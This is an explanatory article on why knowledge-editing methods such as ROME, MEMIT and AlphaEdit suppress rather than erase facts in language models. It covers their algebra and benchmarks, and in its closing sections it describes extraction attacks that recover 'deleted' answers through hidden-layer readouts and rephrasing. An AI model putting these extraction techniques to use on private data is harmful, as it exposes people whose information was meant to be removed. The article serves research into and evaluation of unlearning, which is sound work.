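# Why Knowledge Editing Does Not Truly Delete Facts from Language Models

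## What would it mean to delete a fact from a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It learns facts during training, so a model given the words "The Louvre is located in the city of" will usually continue with "Paris". Knowledge editing, also called model editing, changes such an answer in a trained model by altering a small part of its weights, the numbers set during training. The best-known methods, ROME and MEMIT, change a few matrices inside the network. They are good at producing a new answer, but whether they also delete the old one depends on what counts as deletion.

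People might want to delete a fact from a model because it is memorised personal information, could be used to do harm, or has gone out of date (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023, *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*). There is also a legal reason to delete personal data, because Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies erase their data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reports that machine-learning researchers often read that article as covering trained models too, though lawyers and regulators still dispute this reading. With dangerous knowledge, the worry is that a clever prompt could get a model to describe how to make a bioweapon even if it normally declines to.

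Deleting a fact from a database means deleting the record that holds it, but a language model has no such record. Bogen and colleagues say there is no way to cleanly identify, target and delete a specific piece of information in a model's parameters. When engineers talk about removal, they usually mean training a new model on data without the offending documents. This is expensive and may not remove the information completely, because models generalise. In Bogen and colleagues' example, a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman may still draw something that resembles him. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, reached a similar view in its Opinion 28/2024. It found that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, which usually contain no records that anyone could isolate directly.

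*Engram Injection* (2026) illustrates deletion when facts are stored in a known place. Its system keeps removable facts in a separate memory bank attached to the model. On TOFU, a benchmark for forgetting, recall of the facts marked for deletion was 0.01 before the system loaded them, 0.98 afterwards, and 0.01 again once the experimenters removed the corresponding units. Recall of the other facts stayed at 0.97. But this test did not involve facts learned in pretraining, which the model's ordinary weights hold. The base model had known almost none of the TOFU facts, so no second copy remained in those weights after the units were removed.

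### From prompt to answer

Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. Here the triple is (Louvre, is located in, Paris). The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model supplies the object. Paris is the original answer. If an edit makes the model reply "Rome", Rome is the new answer.

Much of the early work used two open models, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters in 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion in 28). Both are transformers, and they process the Louvre prompt in the same general way. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; "Louvre" might become "Lou" and "vre". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers in GPT-2 XL. From then on every token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds two things to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in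 *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the paper that introduced ROME, write the step as

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where h(i, l) is the vector at position i after layer l. The term a comes from the attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to the current one. The term m comes from the MLP layer, a small feed-forward network that multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It has no access to other positions except through what attention has already brought in. After the last layer the model takes the vector at the final position, above the word "of", and converts it into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. "Paris" comes out on top.

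Since layers only add, whatever an early layer contributes stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. That matters for deletion.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) used interventions on attention to develop a three-step account of how models recall facts. First, early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the vector at the subject's last token (here "vre"). For the Louvre, these might include museum, art, France and Paris. Then information about the relation moves to the final position. Finally, the final position extracts the matching attribute from the subject's vector, typically through attention heads, which often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own parameters. On this account, more than one component helps produce "Paris", and an edit to a few MLP matrices changes only some of them.

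The logit lens is a way of looking at the intermediate steps. At the end of its computation the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix, U, to get a score for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same conversion early:

D(l) = softmax(U · h(T, l))

with T the final position and l any layer (implementations usually normalise the vector first). On the Louvre prompt one would expect the lowest layers to give nonsense, somewhat higher ones to give place names, and "Paris" to climb towards the top of the list as the layers go by. Suppose someone has edited the model to say "Rome". The last layer now gives "Rome", but "Paris" may still rise partway up the stack and then drop out of sight. Patil and colleagues often saw this pattern with answers that an edit had supposedly deleted, and they built extraction tests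 on it.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that its readings are hard to interpret even where it seems to work, because different layers may represent the same feature differently. Finding "Paris" at layer 20 is therefore informative, but failing to find it may only mean that the lens's conversion was wrong for that layer.

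### Five senses of "deleted"

Suppose a developer wants to delete the Louvre's location from a model. Any of the following could count as success, and each is stricter than the one before it.

1. The model no longer answers "Paris" to the exact prompt that the developer used for the edit, "The Louvre is located in the city of".
2. It also withholds "Paris" when the wording changes ("Which city would I fly to if I wanted to visit the Louvre?") or when other text comes first, such as a paragraph about the Mona Lisa.
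3. Nobody can work out the answer from other facts that the model still gives. If it will say that the Louvre stands beside the Tuileries Garden, and that the Tuileries Garden is in Paris, the location has leaked.
4. Nobody can read "Paris" from the intermediate vectors, with the logit lens or a better instrument.
5. Nobody can restore the answer cheaply from the weights.

Restoring a fact counts against its deletion only if the method works without supplying the answer, or if it takes clearly less effort than teaching the fact to a model that never had it. This condition is needed because anyone can teach a model that the Louvre is in Paris by training it on that sentence. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) tests the first possibility by looking for a single pattern of changes to the edited weights that undoes many edits, including edits to facts not used to find the pattern. *Don't Forget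 Your Embeddings* (2026) raises a concern related to the second. Methods that erase knowledge mostly alter MLP layers and overlook the vectors that represent the input tokens, and what remains in those vectors could make it easier for a model to relearn the supposedly erased concept.

The list runs from lenient to strict, but a model that passes a stricter test may still fail a more lenient one. Patil and colleagues found that a defence which hides the answer from the logit lens can still let rephrased questions retrieve it, so a model can pass the fourth test and fail the second. Learned prompts are also hard to place on the list. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) trains reusable prompts that bring edited facts back without changing the weights, which is formally a change of context but in practice much more than a rewording. The paper also discusses the distinction between knowledge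 that the weights encode and knowledge that ordinary use of the model can reach. The first three senses of deletion concern what ordinary use can reach, and the last two concern what the weights encode.

Most of the literature distinguishes suppression from erasure. Suppression keeps the original answer from coming out, while erasure removes the information that could produce it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning (training a finished model to lose specified knowledge), sorts methods by which of the two they are meant to achieve. It calls suppression the more pragmatic choice, since true removal often means modifying all the parameters and it is hard to guarantee that the result is irreversible. Suppression may be adequate for a company that wants a chatbot on its own servers to stop repeating an old fact. It is much less adequate once the weights are public, because anyone can download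 them, inspect the layers and alter the matrices. The EDPB sets two conditions that fall between suppression and erasure, and good behaviour on the obvious prompt would satisfy neither. Before accepting that a model is anonymous, a regulator should have evidence that nobody using reasonable means can extract personal data related to the training data, and that the model's outputs do not relate to the people in that data.

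Researchers sometimes stop at the first sense of deletion. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) describes a ROME edit that changed an answer from Microsoft to Apple. The probability of "Microsoft" fell from 0.258 to below 0.001, "Apple" rose to 0.992, and the paper concludes that ROME "works well on erasing the previous knowledge". These numbers show that the edited prompt no longer produces the old answer, but they don't measure deletion in any of the later senses on the list.

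### What the standard tests measure

CounterFact, built by Meng and colleagues, is one of the two dominant datasets in the field. It has 21,919 records, each specifying a change from a true answer to a false one. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It contains the prompt for the edit ("The headquarters of Gazi University is in"), two paraphrases, and ten neighbourhood prompts about other bodies with headquarters in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent. The neighbours come from a WikiData search for subjects that share the relation and the true object, so the Louvre could be a neighbour of the Eiffel Tower. The paraphrases also begin with some unrelated text, as *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) points out, so they slightly test the effect of longer contexts.

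In the older dataset, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), a typical record contains the question "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?", the answer 1958, one rewording of the question, and one unrelated question. The requested answers in the standard form of zsRE are true, so an edit often corrects a model's mistake, and in those cases there is no true original answer to delete.

Papers then report three scores, under names that vary.

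- Efficacy asks whether the edit worked on its own prompt. On CounterFact it is the share of records where the new answer is more probable than the original one. On zsRE it is the share where the new answer is the model's top prediction.
- Generalisation applies the same test to the paraphrases.
- Locality asks whether other facts survived. On CounterFact it is the share of neighbourhood prompts for which the true answer is still more probable than the new one.

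Meng and colleagues call the last of these specificity. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) also uses "specificity" for preserving other facts, but uses "locality" for confining the edit to a small set of parameters. Here, locality always means that other facts are preserved.

Efficacy on CounterFact is a weaker test than its name suggests. If an edited model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.31 and "Paris" 0.30, the record counts as a full success, and a user who samples ten replies should expect to see "Paris" in about three of them. Hase and colleagues use a finer measure, the rewrite score, which divides the gain in the new answer's probability by the largest gain possible:

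(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

An edit that raises the probability of "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5, and one that raises it to 1 scores 1. The score measures only the change in the new answer's probability.

| To count as deleted, the fact must not come back through | What the standard scores cover |
|---|---|
| the edited prompt | Efficacy, often only as a comparison of two answers |
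| rephrasings and longer contexts | Generalisation, with one or two paraphrases per record |
| other facts that the model keeps | Nothing, and locality pulls the other way |
| intermediate vectors | Nothing |
| cheap changes to the weights | Nothing |

Deletion conflicts with locality. To stop people inferring where the Louvre is, a developer would have to change what the model says about the Tuileries and perhaps much else nearby, and a locality test can penalize those changes. CounterFact does include some indirect prompts, such as "The headquarters of Gazi University is surrounded by restaurants including". Meng and colleagues score the text that follows by how closely its vocabulary matches reference articles about subjects that share the new answer. If the edit moves the university from Ankara to Glasgow, a passage full of Glasgow words scores well, but the measure doesn't check whether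 the model has lost the original answer.

### Facts the model knew, and facts it never had

A deletion test also proves nothing if the model did not know the fact before the edit. Patil and colleagues count a fact as known when the model's reply to the prompt contains the right answer. By that standard, GPT-J knew 34% of the CounterFact facts with single-token answers and 25% of the zsRE ones. An experimenter who tested all of these CounterFact facts and counted every reply without the right answer as a deletion would record a 66% success rate without editing the model. Patil and colleagues kept 587 known facts from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE. Hase and colleagues filtered a tenth of CounterFact in a similar way and were left with 652 facts.

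The comparison between two answers has the same problem in a milder form. Meng and colleagues found that, before any edit, GPT-2 XL ranked CounterFact's false answer above the true one in 22.2% of records and GPT-J in 16.3%. *Engram Injection* reports 14% for its base model.

Filtering facts by the model's reply is sensible but rough. It includes lucky guesses, since a model with little information about a French museum may well answer "Paris" when asked where it is, and may do so again after a flawless deletion. It also excludes facts that the model stores but doesn't state. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) wrote facts into a model one after another and found that, after twenty writes, even facts the model now got wrong were still detectable in the probabilities it assigned. The fairest control would be an otherwise identical model never trained on the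 fact, but almost nobody can afford to train one.

### Replacing and removing

Most editing research measures replacement, where an edit succeeds if the model produces the new answer the editor supplied. This is the right goal for outdated facts, such as the name of a company's chief executive after a new one takes over, because a correct new answer exists. But there is no correct replacement for a private home address that needs to be deleted, and a developer who substituted a false one would be building a model that misinforms people.

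Removing a fact requires a different deletion objective from replacing it, where the objective is the quantity that the edit tries to raise or lower. Patil and colleagues compare three existing objectives. Error injection, which is ordinary replacement, maximises the probability of a false answer. They include it for comparison but note that nobody would want it in practice. Fact erasure minimises the probability of the original answer without specifying a replacement. The empty-response objective trains the model to give a fixed reply, either "I don't know" or the meaningless word "dummy". Hase and colleagues also treat fact erasure as an editing problem in its own right. The same method can leave different traces under different objectives, so a result about replacing Paris with Rome may not hold for a model trained to say nothing about the Louvre.

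Replacing a fact can also make deletion look more complete than it is. Next-token probabilities sum to one, so an edit that raises the probability of "Rome" to 0.99 leaves at most 0.01 for "Paris", whether or not the edit changed the weights that used to produce "Paris".

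## How do ROME and MEMIT change a fact, and what do they leave in place?

ROME and MEMIT are locate-and-edit methods, which pick the layers that seem to hold a fact and then change the weights there. ROME changes one matrix in one layer, while MEMIT changes the same kind of matrix in several layers. The algebra behind these changes predicts much of what an edit leaves in place.

### Causal tracing

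Meng and colleagues chose where to edit using causal tracing, which runs one prompt through a model three times. In their example, the prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the correct next word is "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the experimenter feeds in the prompt and records the vector at every position and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens ("Space Needle"). The probability of "Seattle" drops.
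3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter puts back the clean vector at a single position and layer and lets the model finish.

The indirect effect of a vector is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. A large effect means this one vector carries enough information to restore much of the right answer's probability.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The average probability of the right answer was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring one vector in the corrupted run, at the subject's last token in layer 15, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points. They then restored only MLP outputs or only attention outputs to see which components were responsible. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 points,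 and restoring attention outputs raised it by up to 1.6.

Restoring the output of a single MLP layer had a negligible effect, so for that comparison they restored about ten neighbouring layers at a time. They took this as a sign that the decisive information accumulates across layers. The evidence that pointed to MLP layers therefore also suggested that no single MLP layer supplies the answer.

Meng and colleagues conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact, and they tested this by editing only layer 18 of GPT-2 XL. Hase and colleagues give layer 6 as the default for GPT-J, but they question whether tracing finds the right layer to edit.

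Some facts also differ from the average pattern. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", and restoring vectors at "Electric" did little. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows". ROME still edits at the subject's last token in every case.

### A matrix as a memory

ROME edits only W, the second of the two matrices in an MLP layer. W multiplies an input vector k, and the result, Wk, is added to the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, k has 6,400 entries and Wk has 1,600, so W contains about 10 million of the model's 1.5 billion weights.

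Meng and colleagues treat the layer's weight matrix W as a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. The vector k is a key that identifies a subject, and Wk is the value the layer returns for it. Let the columns of K be all the keys the layer has learned, and the columns of V their values. They assume that training chose W to minimize the squared error between WK and V. Language models aren't trained this way, so this is an approximation, but it gives a formula for the edit.

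To move the Louvre to Rome, ROME needs a key for the Louvre and a new value to go with it.

ROME computes the **key, k\***, by running short texts ending in "the Louvre" through the model and recording k at the subject's last token. Preceding words affect this vector, so ROME averages it over 20 random prefixes of five or ten tokens. Without prefixes, the overall score on CounterFact (the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalisation and locality) fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

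In these models a position receives information only from earlier positions, so nothing after the word "Louvre" can affect the key. "The Louvre is located in" and "The Louvre first opened in" produce the same key. The edit therefore changes what the layer returns for the Louvre whatever the question is, and the relation affects only the choice of value. Changing the words before the subject, or the subject's name, gives a different key.

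**The value, v\*.** ROME uses gradient descent to find a vector z that makes the model answer "Rome" when z takes the place of the layer's output at that position. It minimises

L(z) = average of −log P(Rome | prefix + prompt) + D_KL

where the average runs over the random prefixes. The second term measures how far z shifts the model's predictions after "The Louvre is a", and is there to keep the Louvre a museum. The search changes no weights. It takes at most 20 steps and stops early once the loss reaches 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for "Rome" if the second term is zero.

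This loss has no term for the original answer. Many vectors would make it low, including ones that keep most of the old value and add a component that makes "Rome" much more likely.

### The update

ROME now looks for a new matrix Ŵ that returns v\* for k\* and otherwise disturbs the memory as little as possible:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

The solution takes a few lines. Because the old matrix was the least-squares solution, it satisfies WKKᵀ = VKᵀ, where ᵀ marks a transpose. Adding the constraint, with a vector Λ as its Lagrange multiplier, gives ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ. Write C for KKᵀ and subtract the first equation from the second. What remains is (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and therefore

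Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Requiring Ŵk\* = v\* then fixes Λ:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator is the new value minus the old one, and the denominator is a single number. A column vector times a row vector is a matrix of rank one, hence the name Rank-One Model Editing.

C records how strongly the layer's keys tend to point in each direction. Nobody can list all the keys a model has learned, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 keys that the model produces while processing Wikipedia, including those of ordinary words. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that C⁻¹ shrinks the change in directions where many existing keys lie and enlarges it where there are few. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), if the keys follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance C, ROME's update adds the least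 variance to the layer's output of all rank-one changes that return v\* for k\*.

This is a sensible way to protect other knowledge, but it also protects the old fact. K stands for all the keys the layer has learned, including those that other texts about the Louvre produce, so any change to the layer's output for those keys adds to the error that ROME minimises.

### What happens to every other key

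To see what the edited layer returns for some other key k, multiply it by Ŵ:

Ŵk = Wk + a(k)(v\* − Wk\*), where a(k) = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The number a(k) is the share of the edit that reaches k. It equals 1 at k\*, and it is zero for every k with (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk = 0. In GPT-2 XL those unaffected keys fill 6,399 of the 6,400 dimensions. Rearranging the formula separates new content from old:

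Ŵk = a(k)v\* + [Wk − a(k)Wk\*]

The bracket is what remains of the old output. It is zero at k\* and its multiples, and elsewhere only by coincidence. Even when a key receives the whole edit, with a(k) = 1, its new output still includes the difference between its old value and the old value at k\*.

Locality requires a(k) to be near zero for the Eiffel Tower, while generalisation requires it to be near one for every way of referring to the Louvre. ROME cannot control the two separately, because k\* and C determine a(k) for every k.

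Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) also conclude in *Keys to Robust Edits* that editing adds to old knowledge and does not replace it. Their proof assumes that the edit leaves all the stored pairs undisturbed, which they admit no real edit does. The formula for Ŵk does not require this assumption.

### A toy example

Consider an invented layer whose keys have only two entries, and set C to the identity matrix, so that a(k) is just the first entry of k when k\* = (1, 0). Let u be a vector pointing to the original answer, Paris, and n one of equal length pointing to the new answer, Rome. Suppose that the rest of the model simply picks whichever has the larger coefficient. Before the edit, the layer has learned the fact along both directions:

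W(1, 0) = u and W(0, 1) = 0.9u

Now edit it with v\* = n. The edited prompt, whose key is (1, 0), returns pure n. A rephrased prompt with the key (0.6, 0.8) used to return 0.6u + 0.72u = 1.32u. It now returns

1.32u + 0.6(n − u) = 0.6n + 0.72u

and the model answers "Paris". Setting v\* = 5n makes the edit stronger, and the same prompt gives 3n + 0.72u, so the model answers "Rome".

| Key | Before the edit | After, with v\* = n | After, with v\* = 5n |
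|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited prompt | u | n | 5n |
| (0.6, 0.8), a rephrasing | 1.32u | 0.6n + 0.72u | 3n + 0.72u |
| (0, 1), another route to the subject | 0.9u | 0.9u | 0.9u |

The stronger edit would pass a generalisation test that the weaker one fails, but both leave the same old content, 0.72u, in the layer's output for the rephrased prompt. Anyone who could inspect that output would find it. The choice of v\* does not affect the last row.

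Yan and colleagues derive a similar requirement for real models. When the keys of rephrased prompts lie far from k\*, the new value has to be large for the model to still give the new answer, and large changes can destabilise a model. Researchers have since measured directly whether actual edits work by amplifying the new answer.

The example leaves out that real layers have thousands of dimensions, that later layers transform the result nonlinearly, and that other layers add evidence for Paris. It shows only that an edit can satisfy ROME's constraint exactly without removing the old association.

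### How close are real keys to k\*?

Yan and colleagues measured this on Llama-2, using 100 facts from CounterFact. They compared keys by a normalised form of kᵀC⁻¹k\*, the numerator of a(k). An unchanged prompt scores 1. Rephrasing the subject, for example from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", generally brought the similarity below 0.4, sometimes to the level of a random key. Placing 512 tokens of unrelated text before the prompt gave values between 0.2 and 0.9. If the layer returned the same value for both keys before the edit, an a(k) of 0.4 leaves 60% of that value in place.

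*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) compared the keys of original and rephrased prompts in layers 5 to 25, using 500 examples. It measured plain cosine similarity, which ignores C, so its results cannot be converted directly into a(k). The paper likewise concludes that ROME is sensitive to shifts in the key, and reports that edits to higher layers generalise poorly.

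Despite these low similarities, ROME scores well on CounterFact's paraphrases, which are easier than Yan and colleagues' rephrasings because they usually keep the subject's name intact. After edits to GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found the new answer more probable than the original in 96.4% of these paraphrases. However, the new answer's average lead in probability fell from 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompts to 62.7 on the paraphrases. In GPT-J it fell from 99.4 to 74.1. Partial transfer of the edit would produce such a drop, but so could a value that ROME optimised for one wording of the question.

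The original ROME software does not follow the published formula. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that it mixes two keys: the average over random prefixes and the key of the bare prompt.

 

The code sets the layer's output to v\* exactly at the bare key, so the old value is completely removed when the edited prompt appears alone, but not when it follows other text. Gupta and colleagues' corrected version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key throughout. An average of 20 vectors need not match the key of any actual prompt, so r-ROME may not cancel the old value exactly for any text. Its results on 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J are consistent with this. The new answer's average lead on the edited prompt fell from 99.7 points to 97.8, while success on paraphrases rose from 96.3% to 99.1%. In GPT-2 XL the lead also shrank, but success on paraphrases did not improve.

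The mixed keys can also cause a single ROME edit to wreck the model, as Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*. When the two keys differ greatly, the denominator of the update can come close to zero, which makes the change to W enormous. This typically happens when the subject is the first token of the prompt. A collapsed model may repeat one word endlessly, and it no longer answers "Paris", so an experimenter who checks only for the old answer could mistake the damage for a deletion.

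### MEMIT spreads the change over several layers

ROME changes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT to insert thousands at once. In GPT-J, MEMIT edits the second MLP matrix in each of layers 3 to 8, the range identified through causal tracing.

MEMIT first computes a target vector for the residual stream at layer 8, the last layer it edits. It searches for a vector δ that makes the model give the new answer when added to the existing vector h at the subject's last token. The target is h + δ. MEMIT then edits the layers in order, starting with the lowest. The edit to layer 3 is meant to supply a sixth of the gap between the current vector and the target, the edit to layer 4 a fifth of the remaining gap, and so on until layer 8, where the edit is meant to supply the rest. MEMIT recomputes the vectors after each edit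 because changing one layer affects the layers after it.

For each layer, the change to the matrix is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the facts to edit, and the columns of R are the additions the layer should make for them. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over sampled text, multiplied by a weight λ. λ is typically 15,000, and a larger value protects old associations more strongly.

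*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies the main difference from ROME: ROME imposes the new value as an exact constraint, while MEMIT makes it one of the errors to minimise. With a single fact whose key is k\*, MEMIT's formula reduces to adding a fraction of R to the output at each key k:

k\*ᵀC₀⁻¹k / (1 + k\*ᵀC₀⁻¹k\*)

The extra 1 in the denominator keeps this fraction below one even at k\*. Later layers can make up for a shortfall in earlier ones, but nothing after the last layer can correct its shortfall.

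MEMIT's target also starts from the old content, since it is the old vector h plus an addition δ. The addition could cancel whatever in h pointed to Paris, but the search favors this only as far as it makes "Rome" more likely. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) lists a maximum length for δ in GPT-J of 0.75 times the length of h, so at least a quarter of h remains in its original direction. δ could still remove the information about Paris, which may be only a small part of h. The cap only loosely limits the toy example's tactic of making the new value five times as large, because h includes contributions from all the earlier layers and can be much longer than the output of one MLP layer.

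In a test with 10,000 zsRE facts on GPT-J, MEMIT reached 96.7% efficacy and 89.7% on paraphrases, while ROME, applied to one fact after another, reached 21.0% and 19.6%. Because zsRE's target answers are true, the test measures how well the methods add knowledge at scale and gives little evidence about whether they remove it.

### AlphaEdit protects old outputs more strictly

Successive edits gradually damage a model. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) try to prevent this in *AlphaEdit* by restricting each weight change to directions that existing knowledge does not use.

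They begin with a matrix K₀ of 100,000 keys sampled from Wikipedia facts. A change Δ leaves the outputs for all these keys as they were if ΔK₀ = 0, in which case Δ lies in what they call the null space of K₀. To get there, they compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, keep those whose eigenvalues are close to zero, and build from them a projection matrix P. Multiplying any change by P strips out the parts that would affect the sampled keys, so that

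(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

With the old keys protected in this way, AlphaEdit drops the term for preserving them from its objective. It minimises the error on the new facts, plus a penalty on the size of the change and another on disturbing earlier edits. For the first edit of a single fact, the share of the change that reaches a key k is

k\*ᵀPk / (1 + k\*ᵀPk\*)

which is zero for every key that P removes. If texts about the Louvre produce such keys, the layer goes on returning their old values, Paris included. The guarantee covers whatever was in the sample, and nothing in the method takes the old version of the edited fact out of it.

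In practice the guarantee is approximate, because eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero and Fang and colleagues treat those up to 0.01 as zero. After 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits to Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), AlphaEdit had 98.9% efficacy and 67.9% locality, compared with 65.7% and 51.6% for MEMIT. The unedited model's locality was 89.5%, so AlphaEdit still damaged a good deal of neighbouring knowledge. On GPT-J, MEMIT's efficacy was already 98.6%, which left AlphaEdit little room to improve it.

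### Changing the objective from replacement to deletion

This algebra does not require the new answer to be a city, so a developer can use ROME or MEMIT for deletion by changing only the objective optimised in the search for the new value. Patil and colleagues tested the three basic deletion objectives on GPT-J, editing layer 6 with ROME and layers 5 to 7 with MEMIT. In the table, x is the prompt and p is the edited model's probability. Damage is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on neighbouring CounterFact facts that share the original answer.

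| Objective | What the edit optimises | ROME: rewrite score | ROME: damage | MEMIT: rewrite score | MEMIT: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty response | Raise p("dummy" given x) | 99.6 | 3.8 | 87.5 | 1.0 |
| Fact erasure | Lower p(original answer given x) | 99.7 | 8.7 | 98.7 | 3.3 |
| Error injection | Raise p(false answer given x) | 99.3 | 9.6 | 97.7 | 2.1 |

For fact erasure, the rewrite score is 1 minus the ratio of the original answer's probability after the edit to its probability before, so the scores are not strictly comparable between rows. Patil and colleagues used "dummy" as the empty response because it worked better than "I don't know".

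In the toy layer, an empty response behaves just like a replacement. If d points to "dummy" and v\* = d, the rephrased prompt returns 0.6d + 0.72u, and the model still answers "Paris". Fact erasure can do better because its objective favors a v\* that points against u. With v\* = −2u, the rephrased prompt returns 1.32u + 0.6(−2u − u) = −0.48u, which counts against Paris. But this works by adding an opposing signal, and the third key, (0, 1), still returns 0.9u. Fact erasure is the only one of the three objectives that refers to the original answer, and it lowers a probability at the end of the model without constraining the layers in between.

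### The weights that never change

In GPT-J, MEMIT's six matrices contain roughly 400 million of the 6 billion weights, and ROME's single matrix about 67 million. Neither method touches any of the following:

- the vectors that represent the input tokens, and the output matrix that turns the final vector into probabilities;
- every attention matrix in every layer;
- the first matrix of every MLP layer, including the layers it edits;
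- the second MLP matrix in all other layers, which means 27 of GPT-J's 28 layers for ROME and 22 for MEMIT.

ROME leaves the first MLP matrix in the edited layer unchanged, so "the Louvre" still produces its old key there. The unedited MLP layers can still add information about Paris to the subject's vector. For a name like Mitsubishi Electric, the information may also come from a token the edit did not target.

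It is less clear whether attention layers also store facts. Meng and colleagues tried moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome by editing attention weights in GPT-2 XL instead of an MLP matrix. The model then completed the original prompt with "Rome", but when asked what the Eiffel Tower was, it described a symbol of France and mentioned Paris. After a ROME edit, it called the tower the symbol of Rome and placed it across from St. Peter's Basilica. They concluded that the MLP layers recall the fact and that late attention only reads it out. The ROME examples are good evidence that an MLP edit affects more than the original prompt, but weaker evidence that attention stores nothing. In GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX, the traces led Meng and colleagues to suggest that attention parameters may play a larger part in storing facts.

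A single edit also changes a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. One edit that places the Louvre in Rome changes what the model returns for the Louvre, but the model may well still include the museum in a list of things to see in Paris.

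## Can a deleted answer still be extracted from hidden layers or by rephrasing?

The algebra of ROME and MEMIT predicts that old content often survives in an edited layer, but not how often someone could recover the original answer from a real model. Patil and colleagues measured this by deleting facts from GPT-J one at a time and then trying to recover each answer, either by reading the model's intermediate layers or by rewording the question. With the empty-response objective and twenty guesses per fact, they recovered up to 38% of the CounterFact answers deleted with ROME and up to 73% of those deleted with MEMIT. On zsRE the figures were 59% and 89%. The study circulated as a preprint in 2023 and appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024, with the same main results.

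### The candidate budget

Suppose an attacker wants the answer to a sensitive question, such as somebody's phone number. Patil and colleagues let the attacker run any procedure on the edited model that produces a list of candidate answers. The attack succeeds if the right answer is anywhere on the list. The length of the list is the budget, B, and over N facts the success rate is

AttackSuccess@B = (1/N) Σ 1[yᵢ ∈ Cᵢ]

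where Cᵢ is the list for fact i, yᵢ is its original answer, and the bracket counts 1 if the answer is on the list and 0 if it is not.

Earlier extraction studies allowed an attacker only one guess. Patil and colleagues consider that too strict and describe three situations in which a list of guesses is enough to do harm.

- **Repeated attempts.** The attacker can check guesses, for example by trying one password after another on an account.
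- **Parallel use.** The attacker doesn't need to know which guess is right. Someone who wants to harass a person can write to all twenty possible email addresses.
- **A data owner's check.** A woman asks a company to remove her work address from its model, then learns of a method that reliably puts the address on a list of twenty. She would have reason to doubt that the company had deleted it.

These arguments work well for phone numbers and addresses, where twenty blind guesses would almost never include the right answer, but less well for a question like "Which country is this university in?", where twenty guesses cover a good part of the plausible answers. The experiments used public facts of the second kind because it is easy to check whether a one-word answer is on a list.

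The set-up also assumes that the attacker knows what to ask, but an attacker may be able to infer this from the edited model. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) takes models edited with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and ROME and tries to infer which subjects and prompts the developer edited. It too scores lists of candidates, of lengths 1, 5 and 20.

### Three ways to get the answer out

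Two of the tests need the model's weights, because they apply the logit lens to intermediate layers while the model processes the edited prompt.

The top-token test, which Patil and colleagues call the Head Projection attack, pools the k most probable tokens from each of several layers, so B is k times the number of layers. In their example, a developer has deleted "Spain" as the answer to "The Autonomous University of Madrid is in". "Spain" is no longer among the model's final top predictions, but one middle layer's top four are Madrid, Spain, Catalonia and Barcelona, so the test finds it. Patil and colleagues tried several ways of dividing a budget of twenty on a separate set of 100 facts. The best for GPT-J was to take four tokens from each of layers 17 to 21.

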